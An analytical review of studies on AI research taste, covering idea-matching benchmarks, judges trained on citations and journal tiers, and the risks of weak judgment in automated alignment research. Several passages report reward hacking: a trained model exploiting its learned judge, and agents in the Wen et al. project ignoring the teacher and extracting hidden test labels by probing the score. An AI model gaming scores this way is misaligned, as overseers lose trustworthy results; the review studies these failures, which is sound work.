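*IdeaTaste* gives agents a whole field to search instead of a single paper, which would already make part of the choice for them. Agents built on six models searched papers published up to the end of 2025 in one of four areas, such as code generation, and wrote more than 90,000 proposals. A model then compared the proposals with papers published in the same area between January and August 2026, looking for matches in features such as the problem, motivation, approach and research plan. Rarer kinds of match counted for more.

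Human papers don't resemble one another very closely either. In machine-learning systems, the 2026 papers scored 13.6% when compared with each other. Across the four areas, the AI proposals averaged about 18% of the human level on ideas and 26% on the literature they cited.

The agents identified the same problems as human researchers much more often than they proposed the same approaches. For example, some language models contain many parts, called experts, and loading the few needed for each word can be slow. The approach in one 2026 paper was to train the model to favor experts it had recently loaded, while an AI proposed predicting which experts the model would need and loading them early. The AI's proposal isn't necessarily worse just because nobody published it.

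A low match does not necessarily mean poor taste. Researchers in 2026 could respond to new systems and to each other's latest papers, while the agents had only the literature up to 2025. A proposal that matches what others are about to publish may also be less useful, because someone will do the work anyway.

Models that matched the crowd more often didn't write better proposals, either. Given only a description of the area, Llama 4 Scout scored 4.3% on machine-learning systems and DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 0.9%. But when 11 reviewers rated a sample of the proposals without being told who wrote them, Llama's received the lowest average rating (23 out of 100) and DeepSeek's received the highest of any model (47). Human papers averaged 49.

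*IdeaTaste* takes the reviewers' low ratings of unmatched AI proposals as a sign that these are weaker ideas rather than overlooked opportunities. But the ratings differed mainly on expected success:

| Reviewers' average score out of 100 | Overall | Expected success |
|---|---|---|
| AI proposals with a matching human paper | 39 | 54 |
| AI proposals without one | 38 | 47 |
| Human papers with a matching AI proposal | 50 | 69 |
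| Human papers without one | 49 | 72 |

AI proposals that matched human work received almost the same overall ratings as those that didn't, though each group had only 48 proposals. Human papers without a match also did about as well as those with one. On this evidence, being different does not by itself make an idea worse. The AI proposals were weaker than the human papers whether or not they resembled human work, and the reviewers' main doubt was whether they would succeed.

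Even this gap may be somewhat overstated. The human ideas came from finished papers, which leaves out most of the researchers' failures. Reviewers also suspected AI in 86% of reviews of AI proposals and 39% of reviews of human papers, so they weren't fully blind to the source.

A narrow range of ideas is a better reason for concern than a low match. Chen and colleagues gave nine models the earlier work behind each of 11,683 published papers and asked for a new idea. The models justified 47% to 64% of their ideas by a need to connect separate lines of work, compared with 12% for the human papers. Combining existing methods was the main approach in 23% to 39% of the models' ideas and 5% of the human papers.

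Part of this difference may come from the prompt, which asked for research gaps across several papers and so encouraged ideas that connect them. Each model was also compared with thousands of research teams, and any one researcher's ideas might be equally narrow. But thousands of researchers may rely on the same model, and its tendencies could then shape a whole field.

### Better designs, weaker questions

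The most direct comparison of how well models choose questions and how well they design studies comes from political science. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, asked 19 OpenAI and Anthropic models to propose studies of cause and effect in American politics. Each model made 15 attempts after reading summaries of 22 papers by Jim Snyder, a leading researcher in the field. AI graders and PhD candidates compared the proposals with condensed versions of Snyder's highly cited papers, without knowing which was which. They judged which design would answer its own question more convincingly and which study would teach us more about something important.

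GPT-4's designs beat those in Snyder's papers only 9% of the time. Early models tended to compare states that had adopted a policy with states that hadn't, although such states usually differ in many other ways. Nearly all the models released since January 2026 have beaten the published designs more than half the time. They look for natural experiments, in which circumstances divide people into groups almost at random, as a very close election does. GPT-6.2 Astra won 93% of its comparisons on design, according to *测试揭示 AI 科研能力分化*, a Chinese news report on the test (杨, 2026).

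The results for questions were much weaker. 杨 reports that no OpenAI model won more than half of its comparisons, and that GPT-6.2 Astra did worse than some less capable models. Only Claude Fable 5.1's proposals were clearly better than Snyder's papers. With 19 models and about 15 proposals from each, one model could stand out by luck.

The models' lead on design may also overstate their ability. Some of Snyder's papers are decades old, and researchers' standards for showing cause and effect have since risen. Snyder also had to use data that existed, while a proposal can rely on records that turn out to be missing.

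The two results may have the same cause, because it is easier to design a convincing study of a narrow question than of a broad one. Even an excellently designed study of whether a new ballot layout changed turnout in one county could teach us very little about American politics. A model that starts by looking for a clean natural experiment, and then picks whatever question that experiment can answer, would do well on design and badly on importance. Researchers could test this by giving models Snyder's questions and asking only for a design.

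The human graders didn't consistently agree on which questions were better. Hall and Myers therefore wonder whether question quality is a meaningful target in their field, or whether people value research questions partly because a human asked them. The graders didn't know which proposals came from a human, so a preference for human work can't directly explain their choices. If they had been choosing at random, each model would have won about half the time, so a model that reliably won much less than half would be evidence that at least some graders, perhaps the AI ones, shared a standard. A simple next step would be to let the graders discuss each pair and vote again, since the safety researchers in the test by Baig and colleagues seemed to agree more about clear cases after discussing them.

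## Can research taste be trained?

Training clearly improves models' scores on particular tests of research taste. After training, small models have matched or beaten much larger ones at picking the more cited of two papers and at guessing the prestige of the journal that published an idea. Fine-tuning had similar effects on predictions of benchmark results and of scientists' preferences. But each training signal also rewards things other than good judgment. Nobody has yet shown that taste learned on questions with checkable answers carries over to questions without them.

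### Learning from citations

Tong and colleagues built 720,341 pairs of papers from 2.1 million that appeared up to the end of 2024. The papers in each pair were matched by field and date, but one had many more citations. They then used reinforcement learning to train models to pick the more cited paper from the titles, abstracts and dates. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts each question several times, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. An attempt earned one point for the right choice and nothing otherwise, whatever its reasoning.

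The table shows results for Qwen3-30B, an open model. It got credit only if it picked the right paper in both orders.

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Citations, papers up to 2024 | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| Citations, papers from 2025 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Review scores at ICLR | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| Online attention | 78.1% | 86.3% |

GPT-5.4 scored 81.6% on the first test without special training, so the two are about level. Some of the improvement may also come from the models giving the same answer in both orders, especially for the smallest model, which rose from 5.3% to 61.9%.

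Training the judge only on computer science also improved it in other fields, though how much depended on the model. When Tong and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B this way, it gained 3 points in mathematics and 7 in physics, compared with 10 and 17 when they trained it on all fields. The older Qwen2.5-32B did about as well overall when trained on computer science alone (81.8%) as on all fields (81.5%).

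A model trained on citations could learn to recognize fame. In *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) object that citations reflect the visibility of authors and laboratories, and the prestige of venues, more than the quality of the research. Tong and colleagues partly answer this objection. Their judge never saw authors' names, yet training still improved its results by 8 to 12 points, both on pairs of papers linked to the same professor and on pairs of papers on similar topics.

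Fashion is harder to rule out, because papers from 2025 have had little time to collect citations, and early citations go largely to whatever is popular. *TastyBench*, which tested models on how quickly papers gather citations, also says that citation speed is probably a flawed measure of taste.

Trehan and Chopra propose using authors' own plans as the training signal instead. They gave eight models the goal and results of a recent machine-learning paper and two possible next steps, one recommended by the paper's authors and one from a similar paper. Each model saw 80 such pairs in both orders and chose the authors' step both times in 45% to 67.5% of them. People, who saw each pair in only one order, chose it 61% of the time. However, the authors' step resembled the paper more closely than the alternative did in 80% of the pairs, so a model trained on such pairs could beat all eight by learning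 to pick the more similar text.

### From judging ideas to proposing them

Tong and colleagues then used a smaller version of their judge as a reward model. A second model read a highly cited paper and wrote several ideas for a follow-up. The judge compared every idea with every other, and each idea's reward was

reward = comparisons won / (number of ideas − 1)

With five ideas, one that beat three of the others would earn 0.75. Training made the winning kinds of ideas more likely.

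A panel of three large models preferred the trained 30B model's ideas to those of its untrained version 81.5% of the time. When Tong and colleagues instead trained the model against a judge that had never been trained on citations, the panel preferred its ideas 73% of the time. Most of the improvement therefore came from training against any model judge, and training the judge on citations added a smaller amount.

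The trained model also won 61% of its comparisons with GPT-5.2 and 43% with Gemini 3 Pro, again with models as judges. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that nobody carried out the ideas, and Si and colleagues found that AI ideas can look much worse once somebody tries them. So this experiment shows that a model can learn to write ideas that other models rate as promising, but not that the ideas are good.

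### Learning from journals' decisions

In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) used journals' decisions as the training signal. They sorted the journals in eight social sciences into four tiers and reduced each article to a short pitch with only its research question and theory. Then they fine-tuned small models to predict each article's tier from its pitch, using roughly 2,100 to 5,600 examples per field. Training three models in every field cost about $80 in fees and took 72 chip-hours.

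The test articles all appeared after June 2025. The best trained model in each field named the right tier for between 55% of pitches (public administration) and 85.5% (psychology). Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 34%, and guessing would score 25%. In management, 48 journal editors and editorial board members took the same test:

| Judge, management pitches | Right tier |
|---|---|
| Average of 11 frontier models | 31.1% |
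| Average expert | 36.2% |
| Majority of experts, ties left out | 41.6% |
| Best fine-tuned model | 59.2% |

The models' win over the experts is less decisive than it looks, because scoring by exact match penalizes anyone who draws the lines between tiers in a different place. The experts agreed moderately about the order of the pitches but hardly at all about their tiers. They also saw no graded examples, while the models trained on 4,479.

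When Gong and colleagues showed models two management pitches at a time, three frontier models picked the one from the higher tier 74% to 79% of the time, and a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 did so 84% of the time. Frontier models that had seemed close to guessing could therefore rank pitches fairly well. Training improved ranking somewhat, but much of what it taught was probably where the journals' thresholds lie.

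The highest scores are also suspicious. Two NeurIPS committees disagreed on about a quarter of papers when they only had to accept or reject them. A pitch without methods or results probably doesn't contain enough information about quality to identify the correct tier out of four 85.5% of the time. A simpler explanation is that journals in different tiers publish different topics and kinds of theory, and that the models learned to associate these with each tier.

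Gong and colleagues reply that untrained models can probably rank the journals by prestige and still score close to chance, so surface cues can't explain the results. But an untrained model may be able to rank the journals without being able to predict which kinds of pitch end up in the prestigious ones. Testing the models on journals that supplied no training examples would help separate the two explanations.

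The main risk of training on this signal is that models could learn to judge prestige instead of quality. Gong and colleagues criticize citations for depending on the venue's prestige, but they use that prestige as their own signal. They warn that their models may inherit journals' bias toward incremental work and dominant schools of thought. Standards also change. A model trained on articles from 2015 to 2020 scored 46.7% on the recent management pitches, compared with 58.3% for one trained on newer articles. The model trained on older articles also put about 50% too many pitches in the top tier.

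The trained models' confidence was a fairly good guide to their accuracy. They named the correct tier 94.6% of the time, on average, for the tenth of pitches where they were most confident. Gong and colleagues suggest letting the model handle these cases and sending the rest to people. That would save time, but if the model is most confident about conventional work, it would also be deciding the cases where the journals' habits matter most.

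Written reasoning did not help on this task. Reinforcement learning with written reasoning reached 40.3% in management, well below plain fine-tuning. Mule and colleagues found a smaller gap in the same direction when they trained models to predict benchmark results (71.4% with reinforcement learning and 77.1% with fine-tuning). The models may have learned patterns that their written reasoning could not express, although a better reinforcement learning setup might have closed the gap.

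### Learning from forks in a project

Training a model on measured outcomes avoids the problem of learning other people's opinions. *The Tasteful Agent* gets these outcomes from records of AI agents at work. Suppose two attempts at the same programming task start in the same way, and then one agent rewrites a faulty component while the other works around it. If only the first passes the final tests, rewriting was probably the better choice. The researchers show a model the record up to the point where the attempts diverge and ask which direction to take. They also use single attempts in which an agent took one direction, failed, and recovered by taking another.

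Filtering left 502 questions, 390 from software engineering and 112 from machine-learning research. The best of 14 models, GPT-5.6 Sol, answered 59.7% of them correctly in both answer orders, compared with 25% for guessing. The models averaged 62.3% when the text before the fork contained a decisive fact, but 21.0% when substantial further work was needed to show which direction was better. More reasoning made almost no difference to accuracy.

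The researchers gave one copy of Qwen3.6-27B the answer and had it write reasoning that led to it. They then trained a second copy, which saw only the question, to produce the same reasoning. On engineering tasks absent from its training, the second copy's score rose from 30.0% to 47.9%, or from 42.7% to 62.4% when each order was counted separately.

The starting figure of 42.7% is worse than a coin toss. Some answers may have been unreadable and so counted as wrong, but the low score could also come from how the researchers collected the forks. In the forks from single attempts, the wrong direction is always one that had looked promising to an agent. A model could improve its score by learning to reject whichever option looks more natural, but this habit would hurt in ordinary work, where the natural option is often right.

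The trained model's advice also helped another agent finish more tasks. On 41 new tasks, the agent succeeded 14.6% of the time without advice, 33.7% with the model's advice and 39.0% when the advice was always correct. This is encouraging because it measures finished work. However, the decision points came from earlier attempts at the same tasks, so the adviser had advance information about which decisions would matter and what the two options were. The researchers did not test advice from the untrained model, which might have helped too.

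Training on outcomes can also teach a model to favor quick, measurable gains. *The Tasteful Agent* gives the example of a clean program and a hasty one that pass the same tests today, although the clean one will be easier to change later. If a run ends before anyone needs to change the program, both count as successes, so a method that compares successes with failures can't teach the model to prefer the clean one.

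### Giving credit for later progress

A failed experiment can be a good choice if it rules out a wrong idea. Samanta, Efroni and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What to Investigate Next*, tried to reward such choices. One model chose each investigation and a separate agent carried it out. They trained only the model that chose. The agent could see a quick score for its progress as it worked, but a final evaluation, hidden until the end, determined whether it had succeeded.

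The model also learned to forecast how much further the best quick score would rise. In its simplest form, the credit for a decision is

credit = immediate improvement + forecast afterward − forecast before

Suppose the model predicts that the score will rise by another 0.2. An experiment then fails to raise the score but rules out a popular explanation, so the model now predicts a rise of 0.3. The experiment earns a credit of 0 + 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1.

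Samanta and colleagues tested this on four kinds of task. The table shows results from the final evaluation for three of them, each out of 100:

| Training | Finding formulas, solved | Improving model designs, wins over untrained version | Finding causal networks, solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | – | 76 |
| On that kind of task alone | 60 | 58 | 48 |
| On formulas, physics and model designs together | 63 | 55 | 84 |

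On the fourth task, discovering physical laws, training on that task alone raised the number solved from 8 to 10. All of these improvements are small enough that they could be due to chance. The clearest effect was harmful: in the search for causal networks, the number solved fell from 76 to 48. The quick score is not the only possible cause, since training on final success gave 56 and another way of training on the quick score gave 84. This particular method may have suited the task badly.

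The model that had learned to forecast progress on causal networks, but had never practiced choosing investigations for them, solved 84, up from 76. Samanta and colleagues take this as evidence of transfer. The result is promising, but the increase could be due to chance.

They also had a model compare 400 pairs of research records from before and after training. The share containing a test that could distinguish between competing ideas rose from 17% to 28%, and the share in which the agent kept trying small variations on an unproductive idea fell from 34% to 19%. But Samanta and colleagues also describe agents adding terms to a formula that improved the quick score but worsened its predictions outside the original data.

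### When a model learns to exploit its judge

A judge can be accurate on a test and still be unsafe to train against. Suppose a judge ranks proposals perfectly except that it gives top marks to any plan that mentions a particular fashionable technique. If only one plan in a thousand mentions it, the judge will be right on at least 99.8% of random pairs. But a model that trains against this judge will eventually write such a plan, receive an unusually high reward and learn to write more of them. Training rewards the model for finding the judge's mistakes, including those that a test with ordinary proposals might rarely reveal.

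Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) observed this in measured results in *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*. They trained Qwen3.8-27B to propose changes to how other language models learn. Running every proposal would have taken about 1.15 million chip-hours and cost over $16 million, so they used another model as a judge to predict, from records of real experiments, how much each proposal would help.

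The judge's rankings were useful at first. As training changed the first model's proposals, a judge with a fixed set of records became less reliable and eventually ranked the new proposals worse than chance. Lin and colleagues largely prevented this by regularly running some of the judge's top-rated proposals and adding the results to its records. This targets the most damaging errors, because training encourages the proposals that the judge overrates.

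With this correction, the trained model's proposals for standard language models produced almost three times the average improvement of those from GPT-6-sol, which could consult 300 real records. But the trained model won only 52% of their direct comparisons, and 39% of its proposals made performance worse, compared with 30% for GPT-6-sol. The trained model's average was higher because its successful proposals produced larger improvements. On proposals for another type of language model, it won 72% of comparisons.

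The same repair would be very slow for the judge that Tong and colleagues built, because citations take years to accumulate. Checking the ideas with other models catches errors that only the judge makes, but not errors that all the models share. For many questions in alignment, no experiment can supply the correction, so a learned judge is hardest to correct in the areas that most need one.

### Does taste carry over to questions nobody can check?

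Optimists expect that a model that learns good research habits on checkable problems will use them elsewhere. Several results fit this expectation. The advice in *The Tasteful Agent* helped with new tasks, the model that Lin and colleagues trained also improved a family of models it had never practiced on, and the judge that Tong and colleagues trained on citations got better at predicting reviewers' scores. Li, Pang and Yu (2026) found that reinforcement learning directly on general questions worked less well than on checkable ones, which is a further reason to prefer checkable problems for training. They suspect that general questions offer more shortcuts to a high reward.

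But none of these results shows the disputed kind of transfer, because each new test had a measurable answer of much the same kind as the old one. Citations and review scores, for example, both reflect the opinions of a research community.

Doubters can point to many cases where training carried over poorly, even between similar tasks. *Breaking Barriers* compared models before and after reinforcement learning on checkable tasks and found that the gains carried over inconsistently and could vanish in fields that need a different kind of reasoning. When Gong and colleagues tested their management models on the other seven social sciences, the best averaged 37.9%, little better than a frontier model without that training. The judges that Bao and colleagues trained to recognize novelty were slightly worse than chance at recognizing feasibility. In Hall and Myers's test, newer models were much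 better at designing studies than at choosing questions.

The dispute matters less for some kinds of research. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that current systems "can ask powerful questions". Patel replies that they solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, without that ability, and argues that AI development suits them even better because companies mainly want methods that measurably improve their models. If so, AI could greatly speed up its own development without its taste transferring to harder questions.

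Alignment research would not benefit in the same way. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note written for the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team, argues that the field may lack tasks whose outcomes can safely be used as feedback. The only decisive test of a method for controlling a superintelligent system might be to build such a system. Without safe tests, people would have to reward research that looks good to them, and a model could learn to produce work that convinces them whether or not it is correct.

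Slow progress on such questions is also easy to miss. *three years of progress in 500 lines of code* gave one research-reproduction task to 12 models spanning three years. It found steady improvement in an ability that had seemed to appear suddenly, which a pass/fail score would have hidden. Taste might likewise be carrying over in amounts too small for current tests to detect. *TASTE*, for example, has 92 pairs of safety proposals, probably too few to detect an improvement of five points.

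### An experiment that could settle it

A fair experiment would start with four copies of the same model and give them equal amounts of training:

- the first learns to choose between research directions with measured outcomes, such as the forks in *The Tasteful Agent*
- the second practices checkable problems that involve no choice of direction, such as mathematics exercises
- the third sees the same forks as the first, but with the correct answers shuffled
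- the fourth learns directly from experts' preferences about safety proposals

All four copies would then judge new pairs of safety proposals. Experts would discuss each pair before voting on it. If the first copy beat the second, it would have learned something about choosing research beyond general reasoning. If it also beat the third, the improvement wouldn't just come from familiarity with the format. The fourth would show how much improvement is possible. If direct training added 15 points and training on forks added 12, most of the taste would have carried over. If training on forks added only two, the result would support the doubters.

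About 350 pairs would give an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 60% to 70%, assuming the two copies' mistakes are unrelated. Fewer might be enough, since copies of one model will tend to get the same pairs wrong.

Even if the first copy agrees with experts, it could have learned only what looks good to them. To test this, research teams should carry out both proposals in a few dozen of the pairs where the first and second copies disagree. A new panel that doesn't know which copy chose which proposal would then decide which project taught the field more. If experts preferred the first copy's choices but those projects taught the field no more than the second copy's, the first copy would have learned what appeals to experts rather than which research is worth doing.

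## What goes wrong when an assistant lacks research judgment?

Researchers already ask AI assistants which ideas to pursue, and the harm from a bad answer depends on the judgment it replaces. An assistant with uninformative rankings is merely useless, because a researcher who notices can ignore it. An assistant is misleading when researchers follow its confident mistakes instead of better judgment they would otherwise have used.

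An assistant with no research judgment can mislead a researcher who gives its advice any weight. Suppose she rates ten ideas, and her ratings have a correlation of 0.5 with how the ideas turn out. By the selection formula used for machine-learning ideas, running her top-rated idea has an expected gain of 0.77 SD over an average idea. If she averages her ratings with an assistant's ratings that have the same spread but are pure noise, the correlation drops to 0.5/√2, or about 0.35, and the expected gain drops to 0.54 SD. She loses almost a third of the value of her own judgment and couldn't tell from the ratings.

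Researchers are more likely to trust a wrong verdict when it comes with a good explanation. In Schopf and Färber's novelty test, GPT-5 accurately described what was old and new about an idea but then misjudged how novel it was. A researcher who checked the description and found it correct would have little reason to doubt the verdict.

### Filtering 100 proposals

Models tend to approve too many proposals, which can make them almost worthless as filters. Suppose a laboratory has 100 proposals, of which 10 are worth running. A lenient judge that passes 90% of the good proposals and 80% of the bad ones approves 81, of which 9 (11%) are good. A selective judge that passes 80% of the good proposals and 20% of the bad ones approves 26, of which 8 (31%) are good.

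The lenient judge loses only one good proposal, so it may seem the safer choice. But the quality of the final list depends on how much more often a judge approves good proposals than bad ones:

odds after filtering = odds before filtering × (share of good approved / share of bad approved)

The odds start at 1 to 9. The lenient judge multiplies them by only 1.125 (0.9/0.8), while the selective judge multiplies them by 4.

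The approval rates that Ho and colleagues measured for research plans indicate how current judges might perform. The table applies those rates to 100 plans, 10 of which are sound. The last row uses the approval rates of machine-learning researchers who judged a subset of the plans in the study.

| Judge | Sound plans approved | Unsound plans approved | Plans left out of 100 | Share of those that are sound |
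|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve models, standard prompt | 92% | 74% | 76 | 12% |
| Twelve models, strict prompt | 36% | 20% | 22 | 17% |
| GPT-5.4, standard prompt | 75% | 35% | 39 | 19% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, strict prompt | 66% | 28% | 32 | 21% |
| Researchers | 58% | 8% | 13 | 45% |

With the standard prompt, the average model is nearly as bad as the lenient judge. The strict prompt shortens the list but rejects more than six of the ten sound plans. These are rough estimates, because a sound plan isn't always worth running and approval rates could change in a pool where most plans are weak.

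The harm done by a poor filter depends on how much money and time each experiment takes. Kanke's small experiments cost about $3 each, so a laboratory could run all 100 for about $300 and would not need a filter. But if each project takes one researcher four months, the lenient judge's list would require 27 years of work, compared with less than nine for the selective judge's.

### Asking several models

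Following the majority vote of three models helps less when the models make the same mistakes. If three selective judges make independent mistakes, the majority passes 90% of the good proposals and 10% of the bad ones, which leaves 18 proposals, about half of them good. If all three make the same mistakes, the share of passed proposals that are good stays at 31%. If they give identical answers on a random half of the proposals and judge the rest independently, the share is 38%.

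Taking a majority vote among lenient judges doesn't help, even when their mistakes are independent. When each of three judges passes 80% of the bad proposals, a majority passes 90% of them, and the share of good proposals among those approved falls slightly. Requiring all three to approve raises that share only to 14%.

Models seem to share many mistakes. The agents in *Science Prediction Universe* agreed with one another much more than with the measured results. Approval from three different models can therefore feel like strong support, even though the second and third approvals add little evidence to the first. Disagreement is more informative because it shows that at least one model is wrong.

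### What scientists do with the advice

Scientists often ask for this kind of advice. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) analyzed over half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists who had joined a ChatGPT plan for researchers. When exploring directions, the scientists often asked ChatGPT what to investigate, but when developing a specific question, they typically supplied the idea and asked ChatGPT to refine or evaluate it. OpenAI's summary of the study, also titled *Science at the Frontier*, reports that 68% of the scientists used ChatGPT to develop research ideas.

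Asking a model to evaluate a single idea is risky, because models tend to approve too many ideas and give most ideas similar scores. The scientists followed up on about a third of their requests rather than simply accepting whatever they received, and did so more often when a request required more expertise. But a follow-up can ask for clarification rather than challenge the answer, and the messages don't show which ideas the scientists went on to test.

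AI also seems to be giving many scientists more ideas than they can test. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas et al., 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 scientists in September 2026. In the survey, 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages of research, such as physical experiments.

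The scientists estimated that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. However, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, Hall quotes Codreanu as saying that 46% of those who save time spend more than a quarter of it checking AI's output. For someone who saves seven hours, that is more than an hour and three quarters.

A larger backlog of hypotheses could contain more good ideas than before, but it would still make choosing well among them more important. The scientists also reported a tilt toward safer questions. That fits the models' tendency to favor obvious next steps, although the survey can't show that the models' advice caused it. Hall adds that the survey recruited people through online panels, so frequent AI users may be overrepresented.

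*Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar narrowing across science. The study covers AI tools in general, so it is only weak evidence about advice from language models.

*When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) points out that agents must select among ideas even before any of them reaches a laboratory, because every simulation and model call costs money too. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) says the biggest question for policymakers and science funders is how to validate the coming wave of AI-generated ideas.

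There is very little direct evidence on how much time scientists lose to bad advice from models. A 2024 study by Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then at MIT, reported that top scientists could pick out the good AI suggestions while others wasted effort on false leads. However, MIT has no confidence in the study's data or findings, according to an editor's note in Quanta Magazine's *What Happens When AI Starts To Ask the Questions?* (2025).

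### When mistakes give no signal

A bad suggestion in chemistry usually fails in the laboratory. Bowkis and colleagues argue that poor judgment is more dangerous in alignment research, even if the AI agents doing the research aren't trying to sabotage it. Their argument has six steps:

1. Alignment research has to produce a verdict. Before a company uses a new agent, somebody must estimate the probability that it is secretly pursuing a goal of its own. The estimate has to be accurate as well as reassuring.
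2. Reaching the verdict requires judgments that people tend to get wrong. Nobody can safely give a dangerous system the chance to do serious harm and watch what happens. Researchers have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests, then decide how much these show and how to combine them.
3. The research will therefore contain errors that nobody catches, whether people or agents carry it out.
4. Agents' errors are harder to catch. Training on human approval removes the mistakes that people notice and leaves the ones they miss. Agents also produce more work than people can review carefully, and some of their mistakes are ones a person wouldn't think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test to the model taking it.
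5. In most fields, later work exposes such errors. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travels through an invisible "aether", until experiments and the theory of relativity forced them to give it up. In alignment, the first clear sign of an error could be serious harm from a system already in use.
6. Agents must therefore make these judgments well the first time, and nobody has a reliable way to train them to do so.

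Bowkis and colleagues mention the choice of research directions only in a footnote, as another important task that is hard to supervise. It deserves more attention because a poorly chosen safety experiment can produce a reassuring score, whereas in machine learning a poor choice usually leads to a disappointing one. If an assistant recommends ten more rounds of an honesty test instead of a study of whether the test measures honesty, following its advice would produce a lot of new evidence without making anyone safer.

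Similar studies can also create false confidence when researchers combine them. Suppose the probability that a new agent is scheming starts at 50%, and ten papers each report a result that is twice as likely if the agent isn't scheming. If the papers are independent, the probability falls to about 0.1%. But suppose all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, and there is still a 20% chance that the theory is wrong and the papers provide no evidence either way. The probability is then about 10%. An assistant that keeps proposing the same kind of study makes this false confidence more likely, even if every study is correct.

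The second and fifth steps are the most open to challenge. Some mistakes people make when judging research come from noise or misreading, which discussion and extra reviewers can reduce. Researchers can also learn from mistakes on today's weaker models, where misalignment is often easy to see and does less damage. Bowkis and colleagues accept this, but doubt that methods tested on weaker models will keep working on systems more capable than people. No current experiment can settle that question, so the argument is a good reason for caution but doesn't show that automated alignment research will fail.

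The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is more hopeful. Bowkis and colleagues based the plan they criticize partly on his 2025 essay, *Can we safely automate alignment research?* Carlsmith also worries about people's ability to evaluate the work. But he distinguishes empirical alignment research, which experiments can largely check, from conceptual research, which depends more on argument. He expects that automating empirical research first would make it easier to automate conceptual research safely.

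The alignment researcher John Wentworth is more pessimistic. *The Case Against AI Control Research* (2025) argues that the most likely route to disaster is "slop" rather than a scheming AI. In this scenario, an early system gives its developers a plan for aligning superintelligence that looks good but is wrong, and they rely on it because they can't tell the difference. Much of Wentworth's disagreement with Carlsmith is about whether progress on research that people can check will help them judge research they can't check.

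### Is checking easier than producing?

One reply to Bowkis and colleagues is that an assistant doesn't need good judgment if people can check its work. Checking work is often much faster than producing it, as with a mathematical proof. Wen and colleagues report spending far less time understanding and verifying their agents' solutions than they would have spent proposing them. The researchers in the soundness test were also better than models at spotting flawed plans, so people can catch some errors that models miss.

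But Wen and colleagues had hidden correct answers to check against. Experts find it much harder to judge whether a safety question was worth asking. In the test by Baig and colleagues, safety researchers working alone agreed about proposals only 53% of the time.

Breaking a large judgment into smaller ones may help, but some of the pieces will still be hard, such as deciding how much an experiment on a small, deliberately misaligned model shows about a much larger one. Checking also gets less careful as the amount of work grows. This approach works best where a result has a clear test, and it protects much less against a reassuring study of the wrong question.

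### Can many cheap experiments replace taste?

Anthropic suggests that the volume of ideas might make up for a lack of taste if experiments are cheap enough. The best test of this is the nine-agent project by Wen and colleagues.

The agents worked on a problem that stands in for people supervising an AI more capable than themselves. A strong model learns a task, such as telling which of two chatbot answers is better, from the labels of a much weaker model that often gets them wrong. The score measures how far the strong model overcomes its teacher's mistakes:

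performance gap recovered = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (accuracy when trained on correct labels − teacher's accuracy)

If the teacher is right 60% of the time and a student trained on correct labels would be right 80% of the time, a student that reaches 70% has recovered half the gap, a score of 0.5.

Two researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the agents had 800 hours in total and could submit unlimited attempts for scoring. But a gap this large is strong evidence that many attempts can beat a few well-informed ones when a score shows which attempts worked. The agents also succeeded in several directions that Wen and colleagues had expected to fail.

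But running many agents did not automatically produce varied ideas. Wen and colleagues gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting point, such as using tools that examine a model's internal workings. Without these hints, the agents soon converged on a few approaches, mainly having the strong model learn from its own labels. They made much less progress, although they still scored almost three times as high as the researchers. People supplied some of the variety, but writing such vague hints doesn't take much research taste.

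The methods worked less well outside the original problem. The best one scored 0.94 on mathematics but 0.47 on programming, while the second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics and made programming results worse. A trial on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system found no significant improvement. According to Anthropic's summary, this trial used the agents' most effective method, but according to the technical account, it used a method that had scored 0.78, so the best one may be untested at that scale.

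Agents that make many attempts also get many chances to exploit the score. One agent noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right and ignored the teacher. Agents also worked out hidden test labels by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. Wen and colleagues had not foreseen any of these tricks, but they detected them and disqualified the results. If nobody had known the correct answers, some of the tricks might have been mistaken for discoveries.

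The later study by Chen, Wen and Kirchner took the same approach, with agents that reduced ten measurable safety problems. The agents typically tried about 150 methods per problem. The best of 150 noisy scores is partly luck, and even if all the methods were equally good, it would be about 2.6 standard deviations of the noise too high. But for all ten problems, the leading methods also improved results on a test the agents had never seen, so luck can't explain all of the improvement.

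This study gives less reason to think that variety matters. For flattery, 98% of the agents' methods relied on the same basic technique, and agents that explored more widely did not get better results. Since starting from experienced researchers' ideas hadn't helped either, Chen and colleagues conclude that current agents may not need such guidance. That seems fair for problems like these, but people had already chosen the ten problems and built and validated the tests, and those steps may have required most of the judgment.

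Chen and colleagues also had more success with a leading model. Claude Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 ways of training an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. The best one closed 65% of the gap to a perfect safety score, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. Sonnet 5 was optimizing for the same kind of automated audit that measured its success, and the audit covered only the ten problems. Still, the result weakens the objection that agents' methods work only on small models.

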